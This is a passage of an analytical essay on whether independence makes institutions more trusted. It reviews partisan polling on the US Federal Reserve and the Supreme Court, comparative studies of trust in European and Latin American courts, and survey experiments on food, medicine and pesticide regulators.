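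Three polls taken during the dispute break down opinion by party. The pollster YouGov surveyed 1,691 adults between 29 August and 2 September 2025, soon after the attempt to dismiss Cook. Morning Consult, another polling company, asked about trust in institutions a few days later. YouGov (2026) polled on the subject again from 16 to 19 January, while the investigation was in the news.

| Poll | Share who ... | Republicans | Democrats |
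|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August–September 2025 | approve of Powell's work | 18% | 47% |
| YouGov, August–September 2025 | think the Fed should be independent of the president's administration | 38% | 78% |
| Morning Consult, September 2025 | have some or a lot of trust in the Fed | 52% | 61% |
| YouGov, January 2026 | trust Powell more than Trump to set interest rates | 17% | 76% |
| YouGov, January 2026 | approve of the criminal investigation of Powell | 57% | 14% |

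Across the whole public, more people chose the Fed or Powell than chose the president. In the autumn, 45% trusted the Fed more to handle the economy, and 26% trusted the president more. In January, 44% preferred Powell to set interest rates, and 18% preferred Trump. However, these answers measure opinion of Trump as much as opinion of the Fed. A Democrat who has never thought about interest rates can choose Powell because he is not Trump, and only 1% of Democrats chose Trump.

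Answers also varied among Republicans and with people's views on interest rates. Among Republicans who identified with Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement, 55% preferred Trump to set rates and 7% preferred Powell. Other Republicans preferred Powell by 37% to 20%. People who wanted lower rates, as Trump did, split almost evenly between the two men, while those who wanted rates to rise or stay the same chose Powell by 73% to 8%. But 65% of Republicans wanted lower rates, compared with 35% of Democrats, and some Republicans may have wanted them because Trump did, so a poll taken at one moment cannot separate loyalty from real disagreement about policy.

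The best evidence that the Fed has become a party symbol concerns Powell himself, and it does not carry over neatly to the institution. In early September 2025, only 18% of Republicans approved of his work, yet about half had at least some trust in the Fed. Republicans' trust had risen by 8 points since late 2023, according to Morning Consult, despite the president's attacks. Republicans seem to have been angry at the officeholder but still somewhat attached to the office, which fits Easton's distinction. However, the two polls used different questions, and nearly half of Republicans told YouGov that they had no opinion of Powell. In December, Gallup, using its own method, found that 34% of Republicans approved of him, according to The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump Humiliated as His Nemesis Jerome Powell Tops Popularity Poll*. His overall rating of 44% was the highest of any national figure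 in that poll, according to the Washington Examiner's *Poll finds every major political figure underwater in approval* (2025).

The rise among Republicans may also have had nothing to do with the Fed. Morning Consult found that the share of Republicans who trusted the scientific community had risen by 11 points, to 65%, since Biden's presidency, even though Trump's administration was cutting research grants. Their trust in the health care system had risen by 8 points since 2021. Republicans seem to have come to trust many institutions more once their own president was back in office. This matches the older Gallup pattern and is evidence against the idea that they had become permanently hostile to experts.

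Trump's attacks on the Fed may have prevented a loss of trust among Democrats instead of producing a gain. In September 2025, 61% of Democrats trusted the Fed, the same as in 2023. A party's confidence in the Fed usually falls when it loses the White House, and if the pattern of 2001 to 2023 had held, Democrats' confidence would have dropped by about 20 points relative to that of independents. This comparison is rough, because Gallup asked about the Fed's chair and Morning Consult asked about the Fed itself. Democrats also trusted the Fed more than Republicans did in January 2025, before the worst of the attacks, when it was too early to expect much of a drop.

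Morning Consult interprets its results as a sign that most people may not have been following the dispute at all. In the autumn 2025 poll, 42% of respondents could pick out Powell as the Fed's chair, and 60% could identify the Fed's job from four options.

The parties differ more clearly in their support for Fed independence than in their trust in the Fed. Only about a fifth of Republicans opposed independence, and 40% were unsure. Democrats may have given firmer answers because they were thinking of interference by Trump.

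### Kevin Warsh and a change of cue

Powell's term as chair ended in May 2026. Trump nominated Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, to replace him. The Republican senator Thom Tillis threatened to block Warsh while the Justice Department was investigating Powell, according to WHYY's *Senate confirms Trump pick Warsh as chairman of the Federal Reserve* (2026). The Senate confirmed Warsh on 13 May by 54 votes to 45. Axios' *Kevin Warsh confirmed to lead Federal Reserve* (2026) reported that every Republican and only one Democrat voted for him. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called him "Trump's sock puppet".

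The change of chair from Powell to Warsh created a useful test, because Trump's message to his supporters reversed while the Fed's policy did not. In late July the Fed again declined to cut interest rates. Trump would have insulted Powell again for that decision, but he called Warsh "fantastic" and "a brilliant guy" and mildly criticized the rest of the board (Hoffman, 2026, *Warsh’s Fed holds, but Trump stands by his man*). If Republicans' trust rises and Democrats' falls while the Fed makes much the same decisions, party loyalty is the most likely cause.

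As of early October 2026, there seem to be no published polls that break down trust in the Fed by party since Warsh took over, so it is not yet clear whether Republican trust has returned. Inflation will make such polls harder to interpret. The price index that the Fed uses for its 2% target was rising at 3.5% a year when he was sworn in, up from 2.3% in March 2025, and Republicans' confidence in the economy had fallen to the lowest level of Trump's second term, according to Zawya's *Trump and Warsh's fates are now tied, for better or worse*. A fall in trust among Democrats would also be hard to interpret, because they might be following their party or might sincerely doubt that Warsh will resist the president who chose him.

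An open conflict between Warsh and Trump would be the most informative test. Warsh told lawmakers in July that he would "do my job" if Trump challenged him. If he raised rates against the president's wishes, any rise in Democrats' trust in him could still reflect hostility to Trump. Continued trust among Republicans would be better evidence that an independent Fed can earn a reputation apart from party.

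Trump also can't shift blame as easily now. Richard Stern, who studies economic policy at the conservative think tank Advancing American Freedom, told Zawya that Powell had been "a really great scapegoat for Trump". A president can plausibly blame high mortgage rates on a chair who defies him, but less easily on one he picked himself and praised in public. Appointing a loyal chair may win the Fed some trust among the president's supporters while making voters more likely to hold the president responsible for what the Fed does.

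## Courts in Europe, Latin America and the United States

A Fed chair needs a president's nomination every four years, but a US Supreme Court justice can serve for life. Many European judges serve until retirement age or for one long term, and ministers cannot reverse their verdicts. Courts provide the strongest evidence that independence goes with higher public trust. Most of this evidence comes from comparing countries, and it concerns how independent courts are in practice rather than what constitutions guarantee.

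### Independence in practice

Comparisons between countries contain less information than the size of the surveys suggests. A survey with 40,000 answers from 20 countries provides only 20 levels of judicial independence to compare, so treating each answer as a separate test would make the results look far too certain. Multilevel models avoid this by separating differences between people in the same country from differences between countries.

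Buhlmann and Kunz (2011) used such models to test whether independence raises people's confidence in the justice system. Confidence was higher where judges were independent in practice, but constitutional guarantees of independence made no apparent difference. They concluded that people judge courts by actual events and their own experience. Citizens are unlikely to notice a guarantee that doesn't change how judges behave. The finding is consistent with the evidence on European regulators, whose legal independence is a poor match for their independence in practice.

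A larger study, *Public trust in the European legal systems* (Garoupa and Magalhães, 2020), considered accountability as well as independence. Independence frees judges from pressure to ignore the law, but also from pressure to follow it, so a fully protected judge could be lazy or corrupt without consequence. Garoupa and Magalhães examined whether people trust courts more when judges also answer for misconduct.

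Their data came from the European Social Survey, which asks people to rate their trust in their country's legal system from 0 to 10. They used 322,201 answers from 173 national surveys in 32 countries over 14 years. They measured independence with a score from 0 to 1 that combines eight indicators of how freely judges decide and whether governments obey them. Ukraine and Russia scored near the bottom, and Denmark, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom near the top. They measured accountability with experts' ratings of how often judges guilty of serious misconduct are removed or otherwise disciplined.

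The table shows how much higher trust was, on the 0 to 10 scale, for a typical difference (one standard deviation) in each quality. Both columns allow for a country's wealth, population and legal tradition. The second also allows for each person's age, sex, trust in other people and trust in parliament.

| Quality of the courts | Country factors only | Personal factors as well |
|---|---|---|
| Judges independent in practice | +0.55 | +0.31 |
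| Judges accountable for misconduct | +0.33 | +0.06 |

Accountability therefore adds something to independence in explaining trust, but not much once the model includes personal factors. Their separate contributions are hard to estimate because the two qualities tend to occur together (their correlation was 0.80). That tendency also counts against the idea that countries must choose between them. For example, a country can protect judges from ministers who dislike their verdicts and still remove judges who take bribes.

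Trust in parliament was the strongest predictor of trust in the courts, and controlling for it accounts for much of the drop between the columns. Rehm and Ulrich used a similar control for the ECB and found no remaining effect of inflation or the economy. Here the effect of judicial independence remained, which suggests that people's opinion of courts does not only reflect their opinion of the state in general. As in the ECB study, the control may even be too strict, because a politically controlled court could make people distrust parliament too.

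A stricter test compares each country only with itself over time. The estimated effect of independence was then indistinguishable from zero for most people, and clearly positive only for those with many years of schooling. The test is weak because judicial independence changed slowly in most of these countries over the 14 years. Still, its result means that the best evidence shows people trust courts more in countries where courts are independent, but is much less informative about what happens when a country changes its courts.

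### Who notices

Most people know little about how courts work, so Garoupa and Magalhães expected only the better informed to respond to a court's real qualities. They had no quiz about the courts, so they used years of education and time spent watching political news to estimate how informed people were.

Largely as expected, the more schooling people had, the more their trust depended on how independent the judges were. More educated people trusted the courts less than others did where judges were least independent, and more where judges were most independent. Ten extra years of schooling made a difference of a few tenths of a point in either direction. Accountability affected trust mainly among people who watched a lot of political news, although that result depended on the model.

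In American and West European surveys, people who know more about courts trust them more, an old finding often summed up as "to know courts is to love them". One explanation is that they have seen more of the robes, rituals and reasoning that set judges apart from politicians. If the courts take orders from the government, however, knowing more about them gives people a reason to distrust them.

Garoupa and Magalhães acknowledge that education may reflect values as well as knowledge. Educated Europeans are more likely to hold liberal views of democracy, which presumably include a belief in independent judges. They may respond more strongly to judicial independence because they care more about it, in which case informing other people would not make them respond the same way. An earlier study that Garoupa and Magalhães cite found a similar pattern in American state courts, where the way a state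 selects its judges affected confidence only among the most educated.

De Micheli and Taylor (2022), in *Public Trust in Latin America's Courts*, found an even narrower response. They combined 13 waves of the Latinobarómetro survey from 2001 to 2016, covering 18 countries and about 211,000 people, and excluded years when a country was not a democracy. Respondents rated their confidence in the judiciary as a lot, some, a little or none. De Micheli and Taylor measured institutional quality mainly with an expert index of the rule of law, which covers access to justice, compliance with the law and other matters as well as judicial independence.

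Across the whole population, the index had no significant relationship with confidence. Only university-educated people trusted the courts more where the rule of law was stronger. Compared with people who had not finished primary school, they had 0.1 to 0.2 points more confidence where institutions were good and 0.1 to 0.2 points less where they were bad, on a scale three points wide. Among everyone else, confidence depended more on views of the economy and of democracy, and on personal experience. People who knew of a corrupt act, directly or through their family, trusted the courts less, as did people who had been through a court case they thought unjust. People who had a good experience in court trusted the courts no more than people who had never been to court.

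The difference from Europe may be partly technical, because the index combines independence with many other qualities and 18 countries give an imprecise estimate. When De Micheli and Taylor analyzed the index's components separately, they found higher confidence where governments had not purged judges or passed reforms meant to weaken the courts. The effect of such reforms did not depend significantly on education either. One possible reason is that a public fight over the courts reaches people who would not notice a gradual improvement in how judges work.

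### Councils and constitutional courts

Reformers have often tried to raise trust in courts by changing their legal design. After 1989 many European countries moved decisions about judges' careers, such as promotions, from politicians to new judicial councils, which could include both judges and political nominees. The EU and the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, promoted these councils and typically expected countries seeking membership to create one. They hoped that independence would make the courts work better and that the public would notice.

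In *Failed Expectations*, Urbániková and Šipulová compared confidence in the courts across the EU using years of Eurobarometer surveys. On average, confidence was higher in countries without judicial councils. Having a council made no substantial difference among the newer member states, but among the older ones, confidence was lower in countries with councils. Drawing on studies of ten countries, they also found that councils could improve court systems that already worked quite well but tended not to change badly flawed ones.

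These comparisons do not prove that councils reduced confidence in the courts. Italy and Spain have councils and Germany and Austria do not, but those countries differ in many other ways, and governments may create councils because people already distrust the courts. The comparisons are much stronger evidence against the original promise that councils would reliably raise confidence, because countries with councils have about the same confidence as the rest or less.

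Part of the explanation may be that councils protected judges from politicians without making them answer to anyone else. In some countries, including Italy and several in Eastern Europe according to Garoupa and Magalhães, judges came to control the council that was supposed to discipline and promote them, and the old methods of assessing their work disappeared. Such insulation could raise a country's score for formal independence without speeding up trials or reducing misconduct.

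Some countries have a constitutional court, separate from the ordinary courts, that alone can strike down laws as unconstitutional. Navarrete and Castillo Ortiz (2020), in *Constitutional Courts and Citizens' Perceptions of Judicial Systems in Europe*, examined survey answers from 26 countries in 2010. People in countries with such a court thought their judges less independent and less fair than people in other countries did, although the difference was smaller in older democracies.

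They offer several reasons. Politicians choose the judges openly, opposition parties can ask the court to annul a law they have just lost a vote on, and each such ruling creates political winners and losers. Most citizens do not separate this court from the others, so a quarrel about abortion or regional self-government could affect their opinion of the judge who handles their divorce. Countries have often created constitutional courts after a dictatorship, when people had good reason to distrust judges, and this may account for some of the gap. Even so, the finding suggests that highly visible rulings on divisive questions can lower trust in a court even when politicians cannot tell the judges what to decide.

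### Poland and Hungary

Elected governments in Poland and Hungary took away some of the independence that earlier reforms had given judges. Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, enlarged the constitutional court from 11 judges to 15 after winning power in 2010, and lowered the compulsory retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62. Poland's Law and Justice party won power in 2015, and two years later parliament began choosing the judges who sit on the country's judicial council. A 2019 reform let disciplinary chambers cut judges' pay or dismiss them. The government agreed to abolish the chambers in 2021 after a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice.

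The conflicts made the courts well known. In *Citizens’ Commitment to Judicial Independence*, Engst and Gschwend asked people in nine countries to name the chief justice of their highest court. The shares who answered correctly were highest in Poland (70%) and Hungary (53%), compared with 48% in Germany and France, 32% in the United Kingdom and 21% in the Netherlands. People had evidently noticed the political control of the courts, but they may react to it in opposite ways. An opponent of the government may stop trusting a court that the government's allies have taken over, while a supporter may begin to trust it.

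The survey also included an experiment on whether people defend judicial independence. Its 11,352 respondents made six choices, each between two invented reforms of their highest court. The researchers randomly varied what each reform did, who proposed it and how the judges responded. A harmless version gave the court more administrative staff. The other three versions let the government appoint half the judges, made parliament reconfirm every judge every three years, or let parliament override a ruling with a 75% majority.

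People liked the harmless reform best, but reconfirmation by parliament, which would let politicians remove judges whose rulings they disliked, was only 3 percentage points less popular. The power to override rulings was 7 points less popular, and letting the government appoint half the judges was the least popular. The same proposal was 7 points more popular when it came from non-partisan legal experts than when it came from the government, and people liked a reform less when the judges objected more strongly. Even the government's own supporters were generally less likely to choose reforms that would have increased its power over the court.

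Engst and Gschwend interpret these results as consistent support for judicial independence. But a 3-point preference is weak support, and many respondents may not have understood how regular reconfirmation affects a judge. The design may also have understated support. Every reform, even the one that gave judges more staff, came with a statement from the judges that it threatened or might threaten their independence. Such a strange complaint about extra staff could have made that harmless option look suspicious.

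Government supporters were less willing to defend the courts in countries with more political polarisation and less trust in courts. This is only a correlation across nine countries, and Engst and Gschwend do not claim that it is causal. But it matches the history of the Bundesbank, whose popularity discouraged Helmut Schmidt from attacking it, and it suggests that low trust can cause a loss of independence as well as result from it.

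The experiment measured which reforms people choose, not how much they trust a court after a government takes control of it. Garoupa and Magalhães predict that weakening courts' collective independence in the name of accountability will reduce trust, and the Latin American results on purges are consistent with this. But Garoupa and Magalhães's own comparison of each country with itself supports the prediction only weakly.

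### The US Supreme Court and the abortion ruling

The US Supreme Court is more insulated than any court in the European experiments. A president nominates its nine justices and the Senate confirms them. Congress can then remove them only by impeachment and may not cut their pay. The Court also decides disputes that greatly affect other people's lives and careers. In June 2026, for example, it decided which agency heads a president may dismiss.

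On 24 June 2022 the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that had established a federal right to abortion. The press had published a leaked draft of the decision seven weeks earlier, and Gallup conducted its annual survey of confidence in institutions between the leak and the ruling. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Supreme Court Sinks to Historic Low* (2022) reported that 25% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the Court, down from 36% a year earlier and 5 points below the previous record low. The table adds figures by party from VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, for 2021 and 2022, and from Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) for 2026.

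| Confidence in the Supreme Court | All | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 36% | 37% | 40% | 30% |
| June 2022 | 25% | 39% | 25% | 13% |
| June 2026 | 27% | 52% | 26% | 12% |

Confidence in the Supreme Court fell by 11 points between 2021 and 2022, while confidence in the other 15 American institutions on Gallup's list fell by about 5 points on average. Nearly every institution lost confidence, but only the presidency, which lost 15 points, fell further than the Court. Roughly half of the Court's loss was therefore probably part of a general decline. City Journal's *Don’t Judge the Supreme Court by Its Polls* (2026) defends the Court on similar grounds, citing a collapse of trust in institutions. Longer-term figures give this argument some support. Confidence in the Court fell from 50% in 1998 to 27% in 2026, while confidence in the presidency fell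 from 53% to 27% and in Congress from 28% to 9%.

But a general decline cannot explain why the parties moved so far apart. Pew Research Center's *Favorable views of Supreme Court remain near historic low* (2026) tracks the share of people in each party, including those who lean towards it, who view the Court favourably. The 2015 figures reflect an earlier controversy, when the justices upheld a key part of President Obama's health care law and legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in the same week of June.

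| Favourable view of the Supreme Court | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | 49% | 54% |
| July 2015 | 33% | 61% |
| April 2021 | 67% | 65% |
| January 2022 | 65% | 46% |
| August 2022 | 73% | 28% |
| July 2026 | 69% | 25% |

Democrats and Republicans held almost identical views of the Court in April 2021, even though Donald Trump had by then appointed three conservative justices. Democrats' opinion then fell 19 points by January 2022, after the Court had let a near-total abortion ban take effect in Texas and heard arguments in the case that would overturn *Roe*. It fell another 18 points after the leak of the draft and the final ruling. Democrats reacted to the Court's direction as well as to its decision.

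Republicans reacted to the 2015 rulings in the same way, but their favourable rating of the Court was back to 55% within a year and reached 71% by March 2018, after Trump's first appointment. Democrats' rating is still 40 points below its April 2021 level, more than four years after the abortion ruling.

Insulation may help to explain the difference. Democrats have usually trusted the Fed more when their party held the White House. Their opinion of the Court did not improve in the same way after it overturned *Roe*, although a Democrat was president at the time and for two and a half years afterwards. President Biden's one appointee replaced another liberal, so the conservative majority stayed at six to three. This pattern is close to what the resentment account predicts, since Democrats could not remove the justices who had made the decision.

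Democrats have even less confidence in the elected branches than in the Supreme Court. In June 2026, 4% of them had confidence in the presidency, 4% in Congress and 12% in the Court. Republicans had much more confidence in the presidency (74%) than in the Court (52%), and little in Congress (14%). The 40-point gap between the parties over the Court was smaller than the 70-point gap over the presidency, but far larger than the 6-point gap over the Fed chair in April 2025. Opinion of the Court, whose justices serve for life, is more partisan than opinion of the Fed, whose leaders serve shorter terms, probably because the Court rules on abortion, guns and elections while the Fed mostly sets interest rates.

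The abortion ruling barely changed overall approval of the Court but widened the gap between the parties. Gallup asks separately whether people approve of how the Court is doing its job. *Democrats' Approval of Supreme Court at Record-Low 13%* (Younis) reports that 43% approved soon after the ruling, compared with 40% the year before. Approval among Republicans had risen by 29 points to 74%, while 13% of Democrats approved. The gap between the parties, which had averaged 22 points from 2000 to 2020, was now 61 points. By July 2025 it had reached 64, according to Bloomberg Law's *Partisan Gap in Public Views on Supreme Court Hits Record Level* (2025).

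The gap has since narrowed because Republicans became less satisfied. In the term that ended in June 2026, the justices ruled against Trump's tariffs and his attempt to end birthright citizenship. Semafor's *Republicans drive SCOTUS approval to new low, poll finds* (2026) reported that Republicans' approval had fallen from 79% in September 2025 to 58% in July 2026. Overall approval was 33%, the lowest since Gallup began asking in 2000, and 34% by September, according to Chalfant's *Supreme Court faces sour American public, poll finds* (2026).

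The Court had also ruled for Trump more often than against him, but this did not keep Republicans satisfied, and his defeats did not win back Democrats, 12% of whom approved of the Court in July. Gallup suggested that unfavourable rulings may have influenced Republicans more than favourable ones. German respondents judged street cleaners similarly, punishing failure more readily than they rewarded success. A court that disappoints each party in turn could therefore lose support from both, even if its rulings are balanced.

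The share of Republicans with a favourable view of the Court barely changed over the same months, falling from 71% in August 2025 to 69% in July 2026 in Pew's surveys. They seem to have turned against the Court's recent work but not the Court itself, as they did with Powell and the Fed. Democrats' dissatisfaction goes deeper, and Easton's reservoir of goodwill did little to limit their loss of trust. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Democrats with a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the judicial branch, which the Supreme Court heads, fell from 58% in 2020 to 24% in 2024, when Gallup recorded more Democrats with no trust at all.

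Life tenure protects justices after their appointment, but it also makes each appointment more valuable to the party that controls it, much as Ennser-Jedenastik argued about European regulators. In a Washington Post poll in July 2026, 46% thought that the justices base their rulings on political views (Solmaz, 2026, *More than half of Americans view US Supreme Court unfavorably, poll shows*). Democrats and Republicans also disagree about the Court's ideology. In Pew's July survey, 67% of Democrats called it conservative, while 66% of Republicans called it middle of the road.

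## Food, medicine, pesticide and anti-corruption agencies

Most people have an opinion of their country's highest court, but far fewer have one of the agency that checks whether food additives are safe. This makes regulators convenient to study in survey experiments, because respondents who read a paragraph about the US Supreme Court are also influenced by years of news coverage.

Several of these experiments concern the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), an EU agency that assesses risks from food and pesticides. Morvillo explains that EFSA has no direct regulatory powers, but its opinions strongly influence the European Commission's decisions. Under the EU law that governs it, EFSA should be a point of reference because of its independence, the quality of its science and the openness of its procedures, among other things. The drafters evidently expected independence to help the agency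 gain acceptance.

### A parliament presses the food agency

In May and June 2023, Mazepus and Rimkutė tested that expectation on 1,519 people, about half in Slovakia and half in Finland. Slovaks trust EU institutions more than their national ones, while Finns do the opposite. Participants read that restaurants were increasingly serving aged meat, that EFSA had recommended rules for storing it safely, and that the national parliament had then pressed EFSA to revise its advice. Half read that EFSA refused, and half read that it would change the advice to match what parliament wanted.

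The researchers also varied what people learned about the agency's expertise. A third read nothing more, a third read about the moulds and bacteria that can grow on badly stored meat, and the rest read that the World Health Organization and regulators in Japan, New Zealand and Canada had endorsed the advice. Everyone then rated four statements from 1 to 7: that EFSA had assessed the risk in a reasonable way, that they would support their government in accepting its advice, that they could trust EFSA, and that they would prefer restaurants that followed the advice. The researchers used the average rating as their measure of legitimacy.

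EFSA scored about the same whether it resisted a parliament or openly changed its scientific advice to please it. The published averages imply that the agency scored about 0.05 points higher when it gave in, with a margin of error of roughly 0.13, so any benefit from resisting was probably very small. Participants had noticed the difference, since those who read that EFSA gave in rated its advice 0.65 points less independent of politicians.

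Mazepus and Rimkutė suggest that opposite reactions may have cancelled out, with some people seeing an EU agency that defies their parliament as protecting science and others seeing it as ignoring the representatives they elected. The experiment did not measure how many people held each view, so this remains a guess. People might also react differently to a minister pressuring a national food agency, because they would not have to choose between their own country and the EU.

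The parliament's objection did more harm than the agency's answer. The table compares people who read about the objection with those who read only about the advice.

| What participants read | Average legitimacy (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| EFSA's advice, with no objection from parliament | 4.64 |
| Parliament objected, with nothing more about EFSA's expertise | 4.13 |
| Parliament objected, with the science behind the advice | 4.21 |
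| Parliament objected, with endorsement by other agencies | 4.34 |

Mazepus and Rimkutė did not plan the comparison with the first row in advance, so it deserves some caution. But the objection lowered EFSA's score by about 0.4 points on average, twice as much as the endorsement restored. Legal independence stops politicians from giving an agency orders but not from criticising it in public, and in this experiment the criticism lowered EFSA's standing.

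Endorsement by other agencies raised legitimacy by 0.20 points, or 0.16 standard deviations, compared with no information about expertise (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.40). The effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences between the two countries. Describing the science raised legitimacy by only 0.08 points, which could easily be chance.

After giving their ratings, all participants read a real EFSA statement that expressed care for consumers and their families, then rated the agency again. Its legitimacy score rose slightly, from 4.32 to 4.49 where EFSA had resisted parliament and other agencies had endorsed its advice, and from 4.27 to 4.38 where it had resisted and described its science. The message explained less than 1% of the variation in how people's answers changed. No group rated EFSA twice without reading the message, so part of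 the rise may have come from asking the same questions again.

In an earlier experiment, political objections did not measurably lower support for an agency's decision. Rimkutė and Mazepus (2023), in *A widening authority–legitimacy gap in EU regulatory governance?*, asked 812 Dutch local councillors to imagine a new pandemic and a vaccine approved by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's medicines regulator. The councillors rated the agency's right to approve the vaccine and their own willingness to promote it. Ratings averaged 5.99 out of 7 among those who read only about the approval and 5.93 among those who also read about the scientific review. The average was 6.03 when national politicians recommended against the vaccine and 6.19 when most local residents distrusted the review. None of these differences was statistically significant.

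The councillors were not typical. Only about one in ten of those invited took part, in late 2021, and their average support for vaccination was 6.4 out of 7. Their opinion of the medicines agency was already so high that it had little room to rise. They also read that national politicians had acted on "political considerations", which may have encouraged them to side with the scientists. Still, a well-known agency with a good record may withstand an objection that damages an obscure one, and only 28% of the Slovaks and Finns said they were very familiar with EFSA.

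### Existing opinions

Regulation scholars have long assumed that independence makes an agency's findings more credible, meaning that people believe its science, not that they expect it to keep a promise. *Independent agencies, credible policies?* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2025) tested this assumption on stakeholders in EU food safety, who have a direct interest in the rules and whose opinions may differ from the general public's. Those who thought the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) was more independent tended to find its scientific work more credible, but experimental tests found no consistent evidence that independence caused this. The stakeholders' existing position on the issue had a large influence on how credible they found the work.

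That influence could produce the correlation by itself. For example, EFSA concluded that the weedkiller glyphosate does not cause cancer, while the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, also a body of independent experts, had classified it as probably carcinogenic. A campaigner who believes that glyphosate is dangerous may decide that EFSA got the science wrong and that industry or politicians must have influenced it. A farmer who relies on glyphosate may believe that EFSA got the science right and acted independently. A survey of the two would find that perceived independence and credibility went together, although neither had caused the other. Danes seem to have reasoned this way about the commission on politicians' pay.

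Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call independence "a necessary but partial solution". The results support "partial" better than "necessary", because the evidence that independence helps is mostly correlational. The results are also consistent with the possibility that independence matters only to people who have not yet taken a side, a group that is probably small among stakeholders and larger among the public.

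For an earlier conference paper with the same main title, *Independent agencies, credible policies?*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 ordinary citizens in the Netherlands, Sweden, Ireland and France a few weeks after the EU approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against COVID-19. Some participants read that the medicines agency is institutionally independent of EU politicians and member states, while others read neutral facts about the agency. This is a cleaner test than the EFSA experiment, because no parliament objects and the groups differ only in what they read about the agency.

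The text about independence changed how independent people thought the agency was. The abstract was written before the survey had finished and gives no results for the two most important outcomes, belief in the agency's assessment of the vaccine and willingness to have it. The study therefore leaves open whether beliefs about an agency's independence affect either one.

### The president's name on a regulation

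People who know nothing about an agency may still have strong views about whoever runs the government. *Politics of Food*, a University of Warwick working paper by Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), measures how far those views affect trust in a regulator, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under Donald Trump, the EPA allowed farmers to spray citrus trees with antibiotics to fight citrus greening, a disease that was destroying their crops. Opponents challenged the policy in court, and under Joe Biden the EPA defended it with the same scientific evidence. The researchers could therefore truthfully attribute the same case for spraying to either president.

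The participants were 5,566 Democrats recruited through Prolific. Four-fifths read about the possible risks of the spraying and a reply from the EPA, either "under the administration of President Donald Trump" or under Biden, with a photograph of the president. The scientific arguments were identical in both versions. Participants decided how much of a one-dollar bonus to give to a non-partisan group that opposes the spraying. Three days later, in what looked like an unrelated survey about grocery shopping, they said how much cash they would accept instead of an $8 voucher for orange juice.

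| Democrats' response | EPA under Biden | EPA under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Want the spraying to remain legal | 28.6% | 21.1% |
| Average share of the bonus given to opponents | 34.3% | 39.4% |
| Average value placed on the $8 juice voucher | $1.61 | $1.69 |

Support for the spraying was 7.5 points (26%) lower when the case came from the other party's administration. Trust in the EPA's scientific evaluation was also lower, and donations to the opponents were 15% higher. The difference in the value of the voucher was not statistically significant, so the experiment did not show that distrust of the regulator affected shopping. Donations changed more among participants who drank little orange juice before the experiment than among those who drank a lot, perhaps because regular drinkers had more reason to dismiss the risk.

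The possible danger affected support for the spraying more than the president did. Among Democrats who read about the spraying but not about the risks or the EPA's reply, 46.9% wanted it to remain legal. Reading about both the risks and the reply cut support by 18 points, even when the reassurance came from a president of their own party. The EPA's scientific case therefore failed to persuade many people under either administration, and the party label made it even less persuasive.

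Burnitt and colleagues call the EPA an independent agency, but in American usage that can simply mean an agency outside the cabinet departments. The president can dismiss the EPA's administrator without cause. A Democrat who suspected that Trump could steer the agency was therefore right about his legal power, even though the evidence in this case had not changed. The experiment measures how much party affects opinion of a weakly insulated regulator. It cannot show whether stronger insulation would reduce the effect, because no participants were told that the president could not dismiss the administrator.

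The study also cannot separate distrust of the opposing party from distrust of Trump, because all the participants were Democrats and Trump was the only Republican president they read about. The researchers chose Democrats because Prolific had too few Republicans, so how Republicans would react to Biden's EPA remains unknown. To test whether the EPA's own reputation explained the result, the researchers called it "the relevant regulatory agency" in some versions, and the effect of the president's party was about the same.

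The researchers then searched transcripts of American television news from 2009 to 2024 to see how often viewers would encounter such a cue. When a transcript mentioned an agency's regulation, they checked whether anyone named the president's administration within the same 15 seconds. Someone did in 40% of cases for executive agencies, 34% for independent ones and 53% for the EPA. Formal independence seems to do little to keep the president's name out of news about a regulator. A law that bars a president from dismissing an agency's head could affect most viewers' trust only if it overcame the impression that the agency is tied to the president.

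### Procedures and reputation

People respond more consistently to how carefully an agency works. In *How Does the Vaccine Approval Procedure Affect Covid-19 Vaccination Intentions?*, Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues (2022) described hypothetical vaccines to 2,030 Germans under 70 in March and April 2021, when few people in that age group had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Some read that regulators had approved the vaccine under an emergency authorisation, which requires less data. Others read about a more thorough accelerated procedure that took the same 20 days. The thorough procedure raised the share who intended to be vaccinated by 13 percentage points and the share who trusted the vaccine by 12.

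In an experiment on vaccine approval, extending an emergency authorisation from 5 to 20 days raised trust in the vaccine and vaccination intentions by 5 to 6 points, but extending a thorough procedure from 20 to 150 days made no significant difference. The effects hardly varied with people's political preferences. Careful procedure therefore looks like a safer source of trust than independence, which some people admire and others resent. But trust in the vaccine only partly reflects how people judge the regulator, and in real life they may never learn which procedure the regulator followed.

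An agency's record can also matter more than its legal status. In an experiment reported in *Citizens perceptions of the legitimacy of independent agencies* (2025), Dutch citizens read that EFSA had concluded farmers could safely use glyphosate. Some also read that EFSA responded slowly to urgent requests, did not always follow legal procedures and had shown little commitment to citizens. They saw the agency as less legitimate, but emphasising its scientific standards reduced the damage. Describing the science had helped little in Slovakia and Finland, where a parliament was attacking the advice. Expertise may therefore help an agency recover from criticism of its work more easily than from a political dispute, though differences between the countries and topics could also explain the contrast.

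People may also want agencies to be independent of industry, not just of politicians. India Education Diary's *With these reforms the EU could rebuild public support*, a repost of a University of Amsterdam press release, describes a survey experiment on how the EU should approve pesticides. Support for a reform rose by more than 15% if it required the use of all relevant studies, or only of studies by an independent public body. It rose by 22% if officials would keep monitoring a pesticide after approval and could withdraw it. The first result suggests that citizens care about who produces the evidence, and perhaps about its independence from pesticide companies. The second suggests that they like decisions that can be reversed. Rules that protect an agency from ministers don't guarantee that its evidence is independent of industry or that its decisions can be reversed.

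### Hong Kong's anti-corruption commission

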